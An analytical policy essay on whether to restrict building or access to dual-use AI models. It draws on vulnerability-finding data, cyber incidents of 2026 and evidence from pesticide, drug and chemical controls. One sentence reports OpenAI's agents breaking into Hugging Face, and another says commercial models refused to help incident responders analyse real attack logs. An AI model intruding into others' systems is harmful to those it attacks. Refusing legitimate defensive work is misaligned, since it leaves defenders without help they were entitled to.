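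A short list of approved users has clear advantages while a model's safeguards are weak. Fewer people can lose a password or abuse their position, and large software suppliers on the list can protect billions of people who never use the model. Supporters of a longer list argue that attackers choose the weakest target, which may be a small hospital or a program maintained by one volunteer. Critics add that restricting access may delay defenders more than it delays attackers.

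Automated checks make a longer list practical, but they establish who someone is better than what they intend. A criminal with a genuine passport and no record would pass an identity check. Requiring evidence of past security work helps with this but excludes newcomers. By October, Anthropic was using both methods. It mostly checks identity for Defense Access and asks for evidence of past work at the higher tiers. This division seems sensible because a mistake matters more at the higher tiers, where the filters block less.

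The short list also gives a company a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments can set the rules for access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and that publishing a model gives everyone the freedom to use it but no say over what others do with it. Publishing may even favour those who are already powerful, just as handcuffs sold to everyone would still be most useful to people with the power to make arrests.

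This is a good reply to the idea that open release spreads power evenly, but it does not help a security team that a company has turned away for no good reason, or one that Anthropic's regional rule excludes regardless of its record. Toh and Jain propose that independent evaluation bodies, rather than developers, assign systems to tiers and oversee access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but its October programme leaves most decisions with the company. The US government helps review applicants for the highest tier, which adds a check on Anthropic but may not reassure defenders in other countries.

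### What the head starts achieved

The first results of the Mythos programme appeared on 22 May in an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of those rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but that only 1,094 were that severe.

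Repair was much slower. By that date, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Many maintainers are volunteers, and low-quality AI-generated reports were already taking up their time.

Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws of every severity in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

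| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over these months, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. If reports had stopped on 2 November, clearing the backlog at that pace would have taken nearly four years. The true backlog was probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic may miss the patch. In June Anthropic expected rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

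The counts have other weaknesses. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total of reported flaws was lower than October's because many reports were duplicates. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public list and found several flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found these flaws themselves or learned of them from someone else. VulnCheck mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlaps reduce the credit due to the restricted model. They also suggest that attackers could find some of the same flaws, which makes quick repair more valuable.

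The largest figures date from October. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times as large, since the data came from a survey of a limited number of partners. However, the survey yielded only 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that over 9,300 patches were released, or about 7% of the flaws found.

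Some outside evidence suggests that defenders were finding more flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted entries in the main public register of software flaws and found that the number rated high or critical in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement of Mythos Preview. The register does not show how much of the increase came from restricted models, because companies were also using public models and other tools.

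The web browser Firefox offers a closer comparison. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. Both figures come from Anthropic, and the searches may have differed in effort, but a twelvefold increase is hard to explain by effort alone, so the restricted model was probably much better at finding flaws.

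The choice of model seems to have mattered less for repairs. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times the number of patches known to have followed from Anthropic's open-source reports by November. The company attributes the speed to customers repairing their own code. OpenAI said in April that its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixes for over 3,000 high and critical flaws. A developer with a head start may therefore make better use of it by paying for repairs than by searching for more flaws.

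### Flaws found and harm prevented

None of these figures includes attacks that failed or never happened. Finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone fixes it, users install the fix, and an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw. The fix can even help attackers for a while, because it shows them the flaw in systems that have not yet installed it.

Anthropic's May update contains one direct example of prevented harm. Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This case did not involve software flaws, however, and a single case can't show how often the programme prevents harm. A better test would compare successful attacks on organisations in the programme with those on similar organisations outside it, before and after the first group gained access.

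The value of the patches also depends on what attackers will be able to do later. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The patch could prevent a great deal of harm if attackers soon get a model as good as Mythos Preview, by theft or from a rival developer. It prevented little if they would have had only older tools and missed the flaw for many more years, as they might have. Only a halt that applied to every developer would have made most of these repairs less urgent.

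## The case that both controls erode and defences matter more

A third group expects rivals to reproduce any dangerous capability eventually, whether the first developer refuses to build it or builds it and restricts access. Either control then gives defenders more time, and its benefit depends on how well they use that time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could make it much easier to carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions of people, but she doubts that anyone can permanently stop models with that capability from spreading.

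### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time, so it moves as models improve. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, and few organisations can afford it, but the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

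Both controls erode because chips improve, researchers find training methods that need less computation, and later developers can distil earlier models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He adds that the cost of training has fallen much less.

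Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train at first, and the cost falls by two-thirds a year (both numbers are invented). After two years it costs $11 million, and after four years $1.2 million. Inspectors who had to watch a handful of companies at the start then have to watch thousands. Access controls also fail, because although the original developer may still guard its model perfectly, misusers no longer need that model.

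The risk of misuse depends mostly on whether models reach a fixed level of capability, because a terrorist needs a model that is good enough, not the best one. Toner says her argument doesn't cover a different danger, that AI systems escape human control. She thinks export controls on chips could limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, although they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. Her argument therefore counts against a halt that governments justify by misuse alone, but it doesn't address the fear of losing control, which is the main reason for the MIRI treaty.

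### A lasting barrier or a limited delay

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes a lasting nonproliferation regime. Under this regime, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and safeguards would stop hosted models from helping with attacks.

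The case for such a regime starts from premises that Toner shares: enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try, current defences can't reliably stop them, and one success could be a catastrophe. The regime is also less ambitious than it sounds, because this part of the strategy targets terrorists and similar groups rather than rival great powers. A barrier that a state could get past may still stop a small group with little money and few experts. If an attack has no good defence, such a regime may be the only option.

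Toner replies that the regime would have to become more intrusive each year while achieving less. As the necessary computing power shrinks, authorities would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and eventually ordinary people's computers. She would treat the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

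One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay wide availability, which is why Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years. The other is to anticipate the capability earlier, and her example is tests that measure how much a model helps novices make biological weapons. OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

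The two sides often agree more than they seem to. When Toner questions supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, protection against Chinese theft of American models, and time for defenders to prepare, which is much the same as what she wants. The two sides still disagree about what to do once the delay ends and how much to spend on preparing for its end.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), sort preparations for harmful uses of AI by when they take effect. Some measures avoid a harmful use, others defend against it once it is under way, and others remedy the damage. For ransomware, that could mean prosecuting the gangs, patching a hospital's software and keeping backups offline. The backups help whether or not the gang used AI, and regardless of which model it used.

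Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the marginal-risk method, make a similar argument for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think nonproliferation could make society more fragile, because it concentrates AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They add that defences outside the model often have information the model lacks, which makes them better suited to some kinds of misuse. For example, someone who asks a model for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender, the link and the attachment.

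OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* is a current example in computer security. It pairs AI tools with human experts to repair open-source software. Security engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write the patch and the tests. This addresses the repair bottleneck in Anthropic's programme.

In biology, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment for quick distribution in an outbreak. Good respirators work even against new airborne pathogens, so a government can buy them without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. The stockpile won't protect people infected before anyone notices the outbreak, which is one reason Toner also wants better disease monitoring.

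### When restriction delays the wrong people

Some critics argue that restrictions can even make society less safe. Gomes expects that if a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, countries without their own computing power will depend more on foreign providers, and demand will move to suppliers outside Western rules. Activity that a provider could have monitored would then go unmonitored.

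Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. US authorities also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, which suggests that production controls can be evaded too. But employees who use unapproved chatbots aren't terrorists, and neither figure shows that harm increased. A restriction backfires only if it causes more harm by driving some people out of sight than it prevents by stopping others, and Gomes doesn't measure either.

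Gomes would let model weights circulate and build the safeguards into chips, which would log large training runs and check in regularly with an authority. This plan depends on much of the same unfinished chip technology that a halt on training would need, and older chips would lack it for years.

There is more direct evidence that a restriction can cut off defenders. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, while attackers with their own models were unaffected. The government exempted some trusted partners two weeks later,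 and international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. No one has shown that an attack succeeded because of the interruption, and a better-designed order could have exempted allies from the start.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's response team used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker after OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. Commey notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much the refusals delayed the team.

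Trusted access is meant to prevent such refusals, but how well it does so depends largely on the tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, as the starting point for most defenders, and reserves specially trained security models for Daybreak Red. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), one of those models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of advanced security requests in testing, compared with 2% for the Daybreak Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% for the ordinary version. The requests included chaining exploits and bypassing logins, which many defenders never need to do. Defenders who needed help with these tasks would have gained almost nothing from approval for the lower tier.

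### Commey's model

Commey also puts the argument in mathematical form, supposing that a laboratory has already built a model useful for both attack and defence and restricts access to it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, look for a substitute, and so do the many defenders whom the laboratory hasn't admitted. A substitute may come from theft, distillation, a reseller or a rival's release.

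Adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate of λS a year, and defenders at λD. The chance that a member of a group has one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's main example sets λS at 0.95 and λD at 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders have a substitute.

Under immediate release, both groups would have the model from the first day. Under restriction, the group that finds substitutes at a higher rate has access for longer on average, so adversaries gain an advantage exactly when their rate, λS, exceeds the defenders' rate, λD. With Commey's rates, a given defender still finds a substitute before a given adversary about 42% of the time.

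By the same numbers, a release after a year would help the 50% of defenders and the 39% of adversaries who would otherwise still have nothing. Defenders would gain more unless the model is over 28% more useful to an adversary than to a defender. Nobody can measure usefulness that precisely, so the example does not reliably show which group would gain more.

### How long a head start needs to be

Commey's model also covers the compromise that Toner and several developers favour, in which selected defenders get the AI model before everyone else. The defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ a year, and the laboratory publishes the AI model at time τ. The head start works only if the protection is ready before the release and before adversaries find a substitute.

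The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that an adversary still has no substitute at that time is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start until τ gives

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the release.

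If protection takes six months on average (μ = 2) and the head start also lasts six months (τ = 0.5), the chance of success is about 52% with Commey's λS of 0.95. If adversaries find substitutes in four months on average (λS = 3), the chance drops to about 37%. The table shows how it changes if the laboratory waits longer or the defenders work faster.

| | λS = 0.95 | λS = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection takes 6 months, release after 6 months | 52% | 37% |
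| Protection takes 6 months, release after 12 months | 64% | 40% |
| Protection takes 6 months, no release | 68% | 40% |
| Protection takes 3 months, release after 6 months | 74% | 55% |

In both columns, halving the time that protection takes helps more than never releasing the model. This supports the third group's emphasis on defences, but it also shows how much that group asks of defenders. Anthropic's open-source scans have left nearly four years of repairs outstanding, so a typical flaw might wait about two years. A two-year average (μ = 0.5), with a six-month head start and Commey's λS, gives a success rate of only 18%.

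All these rates are illustrative. Commey says that nobody has measured how quickly adversaries or defenders find substitutes, and his model treats the two searches as independent. In practice, one published open-weight model would reach both groups on the same day.

His results don't favour release in general either. He compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: lasting access controls, a head start followed by release, immediate release with removable safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. Release with safeguards came out best in 44% of the combinations, the head start in 31%, lasting controls in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations, not probabilities. When he widened the ranges of the assumptions, lasting controls came out best in 32%.

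The model also omits the option of not building the system. If every developer had to halt, λS would fall because there would be fewer rival models to steal or download. If only one developer halted, adversaries would still have most of their other routes, and defenders would lose their head start.

### Opportunists have fewer substitutes

The claim that restriction delays the wrong people is strongest for states and professional criminals, who have other ways to get the capability. Opportunists usually don't. If they find substitutes at a rate close to zero, a release gives nearly all of them a capability they would otherwise have lacked. With equally large groups and Commey's rates, after a year a release would give the capability to an extra 50 defenders, 39 sophisticated adversaries and almost 100 opportunists for every 100 in each group.

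Whether that is a good trade depends on what opportunists can do with the model, and many would achieve nothing. In Commey's comparison, lasting access controls came out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations where harm from opportunists was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% where it was in the highest quarter. Removable safeguards help a little, because casual misusers may not know how to remove them or may not bother, at least until someone posts a version without them.

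The argument that restriction backfires is convincing when applied to attackers who already have an equivalent tool, but weak when applied to people who would get their first one from the release. A developer should ask which group could do more damage with the capability in question, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology.

### The disclosures of October 2026

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October 2026, and some people in the field began talking about a "Black October". The table is based on *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), a review of what happened next by the security company Hacktron.

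| Problem | Fixed or contained | Known attacks by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in PHP, a language that runs about 70% of websites | 21 October | Widespread attempts; 24 firewalls taken over |
| Flaw in Brotli, a compression tool | 21 October | The US cyber agency CISA cites active attacks; few details |
| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Early August | Confirmed; attackers installed crypto-mining software |
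| Flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting system | 21 October | None reported, but attacks on an earlier flaw |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | 17 October | None confirmed |

AI helped discover the PHP flaws. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and had found a way to exploit it by 11 August. PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), they had put off fixing it because nobody had shown how to attack it and they couldn't agree on a safe repair.

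People disagree about how much the models contributed. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) says that a human decided where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004. Wiz, which found the flaws separately, says that AI let one researcher do in a week what would have taken a large team months. OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) reports that Calif's researcher said he had used no special models and no tools that were unavailable to others. If he is right, restricting only the strongest models would not have kept this discovery from a skilled attacker.

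What AI did for the attackers is less clear. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws four days before they became public, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details. Investigators of the firewall attacks found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. The other four problems appeared in the same week, but that doesn't show that AI caused them. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI models caused Black October, although they clearly helped to bring about its most prominent case.

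The PHP exploit has to be adapted to each target. In Hacktron's test, frontier models did this in hours, while the open-weight models failed. If that result holds more widely, attackers without access to a frontier model faced a real obstacle in October. Hacktron expects the gap between open-weight and frontier models to narrow.

### Hardening takes time

The October cases also show that repairs can use up much of the buffer. The patch came 71 days after Calif's report, even though the PHP team treated the problem as its top priority. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the foundation behind PHP has one full-time employee, and that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took sites offline as a precaution.

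The plan for a quiet, coordinated release also broke down. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack, and another company released patched software early, which let attackers study the fix before most users could install it. Attackers soon made millions of attempts. A week after disclosure, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet had fallen by about 67%, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Plex's fix was available more than two months before the attacks began, but users who hadn't installed it were still vulnerable.

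Repairs were much faster where one organisation could act for everybody. Google's Chrome browser blocked the weak eMudhra keys within two hours of the report, without its users having to do anything, and other browsers followed. A short buffer may therefore be enough for browsers and large online services, but far too short for firewalls, home servers and old websites. Those slower systems would probably gain most from automatic updates and from replacing unsupported software.

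The damage so far seems smaller than the warnings suggested. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. A security researcher told Information Age, in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later, so that number may rise.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had become public in April. He thought the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and that little had changed in more than a month. He took this as evidence against people who had predicted a disaster.

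In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) partly retracted this on 30 October. He still largely stands by the argument, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and gives more credit to those who predicted a period of instability. He also mentions that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox. An attacker would still have to lure people to such a site, and Lambert thinks these extra steps explain why many discoveries don't lead to harm.

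His caution seems right. A month is a short time in which to judge whether an open-weight model causes harm, because attackers need time to adopt it and victims need time to notice. The events of October don't refute his original claim either, since defenders using hosted models made the best-documented discovery, and nobody has tied the confirmed attacks to GLM-5.3.

### When no defence is ready

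Toner thinks adaptation could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, if a new technique suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking, or if the defences prove too hard to build. Defences are already hard to build in biology. Developers can patch a program in days once they understand the flaw, but a vaccine against an unknown germ has to go through trials and mass production, and many people can die before it arrives.

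In such cases the two controls become more valuable, even to someone who expects both to erode. If a defence takes 24 months to build and a rival publishes an equivalent open-weight model after six, society is exposed for 18 months. If an international rule delays the rival by a further year, the exposure falls to six months. An access control at one company protects only the first six months, and only if nobody steals the weights. But if no one starts building the defence, the extra year only postpones the exposure.

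## Evidence from physical hazardous goods: pesticides, drugs, CFCs and fissile material

Governments have chosen between production and access controls on physical goods for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The closest counterpart to a production control is a rule that stops people from making a product or takes it off the market, while the closest to an access control leaves the product on sale but limits who can have it, how much they can buy or where they keep it. The comparison is inexact in places, since a country that bans a pesticide, for example, usually has no power over the foreign factories that make it.

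### Pesticides: locked boxes and bans

Farm pesticides account for many suicides in rural Asia. The World Health Organization and the pesticide industry promoted locked storage to prevent these deaths because it let farmers keep using their normal products. In *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a farming district of Sri Lanka with a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns communities, rather than individuals, to receive a measure.

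The team gave lockable containers to farming households in 90 communities and gave none to another 90 communities. The trial covered 53,382 households with about 224,000 people. For three years, staff who did not know which group a patient belonged to collected cases from hospitals, police and coroners. They counted 611 deliberate poisonings in the communities with containers and 641 in the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate was 7% lower with containers, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 8% higher. A small benefit is therefore possible, but the one-third reduction the team had designed the trial to detect is very unlikely.

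Imperfect compliance explains only part of this. After three years, 53% of surveyed households in the container group locked their pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% in the other group. If the locks had prevented every case in the households that used them, and those households had been at average risk, the rate would have fallen by about half. The containers were also no more effective in the first year than in the third. One weakness of locked storage is that the person at risk may live with the person who holds the key.

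Sri Lanka phased out three of the most dangerous pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* compares later police figures with the trend from 2001 to 2010. Between 2011 and 2015, the rate of pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people, and the overall suicide rate fell by 21%. The rate for all other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, so few people seem to have switched methods.

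This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the bans covered the whole country. Better medical care or the end of the civil war in 2009 could have contributed to the fall. Pearson and colleagues also counted mainly attempts, while the ban study counted deaths. A ban on the most toxic products can save lives even if the number of attempts stays the same. After Bangladesh introduced a similar ban in 2000, the share of patients hospitalised for pesticide poisoning who died fell from 15.1% to 9.5%, according to *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh*. Both groups in the Sri Lankan trial were living under the bans, so the trial measured what locks add to a ban. Locks might achieve more in a country without one.

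Results from other countries make it harder to attribute the falls to coincidence. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* reviews nine studies from six Asian countries, all of which found fewer pesticide suicides after a ban. In the six studies that accounted for earlier trends, the falls ranged from 28% to 60.5%. The evidence is of mixed quality, since only one of the nine had a low risk of bias in every respect.

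*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, provides the most direct comparison between production and access controls. One of those reviews covered 23 studies in 15 countries and concluded that bans worked better than requiring buyers to have a licence. Suicides by other methods did not generally increase, although there were some increases in India and Taiwan.

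The bans also seem to have done farmers little harm. Pesticide use in Bangladesh went up after its ban, and Pearson and colleagues cite research that found little or no effect on crop yields in Sri Lanka. Farmers could switch to products that killed pests about as well but were less deadly to people. A ban does much more harm when the dangerous property is also the useful one, as with an AI model whose hacking ability comes from its skill at programming.

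### Paracetamol: smaller packs

In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, a shop or pharmacy could sell in one pack. This was an access control, since anyone could still buy the drug. It required nothing from the buyer's household because manufacturers changed the packs and shops sold them.

After a rule restricted pack sizes, average annual deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell by 27%, from 212 to 154 (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*). Researchers disagreed about the cause. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, the study Buckley and Gunnell were discussing, compared the fall with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the rule was responsible.

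Keith Hawton and colleagues, who followed deaths for about 11 years after the change, reached a more favourable conclusion in the *BMJ* in 2013. They estimated that there were 765 fewer deaths than earlier trends predicted, a reduction of 43%. Allowing for the decline in other suicides made little difference. In their analysis, registrations for a liver transplant fell by 61%, though *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* gives that figure as the fall in deaths and liver transplants.

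The rule probably saved lives, but the evidence is less consistent than for pesticide bans. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that Scotland had the same rule but did not see the same benefits. Overdoses also remain common. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* cites an estimate of 50,000 hospital visits a year in England and reports concern that some retailers have become less careful.

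Even so, smaller packs seem to have done more than locked boxes. They reduce the amount in an ordinary home without relying on anyone to keep a box locked, and they can help people who act on impulse. They would do very little to stop someone with a plan and plenty of time.

### Cocaine: fields, laboratories and shipments

Unlike suicide prevention, which deals with individuals who mostly act alone, drug controls have to work against businesses that spend money to get around them. The best-studied example is Plan Colombia, a programme that Colombia and the United States began around 2000 to reduce cocaine production and weaken armed groups. It included eradication, which destroys coca plants, and interdiction, which blocks trafficking routes and seizes shipments.

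Mejia and Restrepo (2016), in *The economics of the war on illegal drug production and trafficking*, built a model to compare the two. In the model, the government fights growers and traffickers over scarce inputs at successive stages of the trade, mainly land for coca and routes out of the country. When one input becomes scarcer, its price rises and growers and traffickers use more of other inputs. Growers who lose land, for example, farm the rest more intensively. Mejia and Restrepo fitted the model to Colombian data and calculated how much more the United States would have to spend to remove one more kilogram of cocaine from the market. The table compares the published figures with those from an earlier version, Mejía and Restrepo (2011), in *The War on Illegal Drug Production and Trafficking*.

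| Version | Where they count the kilogram | Eradication | Interdiction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Wholesale markets in transit countries | $19,000 | $7,800 | 2.4 |
| 2016 | Retail markets | $940,000 | $175,000 | 5.4 |

Interdiction is cheaper in both versions, but the amounts differ widely, and only partly because the kilogram is counted at different points. *Plan Colombia* (Mejía, 2016), a policy review, puts the retail figure for aerial spraying at about $240,000, roughly a quarter of the journal's estimate for eradication. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any individual estimate.

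Growers' responses explain much of the difference. Citing the same research, Ingraham (2016), in *War on drugs yielded little*, reports that yields rose from about 4.3 to 6.6 kilograms of cocaine per hectare a year between 2000 and 2008, while the area under coca fell from about 160,000 to 85,000 hectares over roughly the same period. On these figures, a little over half the land could produce about four-fifths as much cocaine. Coca is also a small part of the drug's final value. Mejía values the 2008 crop at about $600 million and the whole Colombian business at $7.5 billion, so even a large rise in the cost of growing coca adds little to the street price.

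Because of a diplomatic dispute, Colombia promised in 2006 not to spray coca within 10 kilometres of its border with Ecuador. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, by Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, compares land on either side of the 10-kilometre line. This tests the effect of spraying better than comparing sprayed and unsprayed regions would, because the government normally sprays where there is most coca. Each additional hectare sprayed reduced coca by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, so removing one hectare of coca took 33 to 45 hectares of spraying. If some growers moved to the unsprayed side of the line, the true effect was even smaller.

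Colombia changed its approach after 2006, and by 2009 it had cut spraying by 40%, increased cocaine seizures by 60% and raised the number of laboratories it destroyed each year by 26%. Mejía reports that the net supply of Colombian cocaine fell by more than half, and that the price of a pure gram in the United States rose from $122 in 2007 to $186 in 2009. Mexico's offensive against traffickers, which began at about the same time, may also have pushed up prices. Other price data cited by Ingraham show a slight fall between 2000 and 2008.

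Interdiction had drawbacks too. Traffickers moved operations to Mexico and Central America, and Mejía cites research suggesting that the shortage may account for a 10 to 14% increase in violence in Mexico. Treating drug users looked much cheaper than interdiction or eradication, at $12,500 to $68,705 per kilogram of consumption avoided. But Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher whom Ingraham quotes, estimates that a kilogram of cocaine costs American society about $215,000. That would make interdiction worth its $175,000 cost, but not eradication, which costs $940,000.

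Newer research suggests that limiting cultivation mattered more than these estimates imply. Marginal Revolution's *The cocaine problem seems to be getting worse again* (2026) reprints the summary of a working paper by Xinming Du and colleagues. After 2015, peace talks and court rulings weakened enforcement, and coca growing spread to record levels. The researchers compared American counties with more and less prior exposure to cocaine, and attribute 1,000 to 1,500 extra overdose deaths a year to the increase in coca growing. They value the loss at about $48,000 a year per hectare of coca.

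That figure allows a rough check on whether spraying is worth the money. At Mejía's price of $2,400 per hectare sprayed, the border results imply that removing one hectare of coca costs about $80,000 to $110,000. Spraying would have to keep that hectare clear for around two years to pay for itself, and growers can be harvesting again within months. Du and colleagues' results therefore strengthen the case for reducing the amount of coca, but they don't make spraying a good way to do it.

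The Colombian evidence gives access controls only qualified support, because Mejía counts the destruction of laboratories as interdiction, and laboratories are part of production. He attributes interdiction's success to hitting the trade where most of the value has been added and replacements are hardest to find. A laboratory costs between $500,000 and $1 million, whereas a grower can replant a field cheaply. A control on AI production would likewise have to target a stage that developers cannot easily replace.

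### Methamphetamine: how fast supply recovered

The United States briefly found such a stage in the methamphetamine trade. In mid-1995 the authorities disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared drug prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the operation. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

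The price returned to its earlier level within four months, while purity, hospital admissions and arrests took about 18 months to return to near theirs. If admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of them, which is a real benefit but small compared with the initial fall.

The operation worked because a few suppliers provided a large share of the precursors. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that its success may be hard to repeat for drugs with less centralised supply, such as cocaine and heroin. Even with so few suppliers, the effect did not last, because producers eventually found other sources. Controlling a good through a few suppliers therefore also requires stopping new ones from replacing them.

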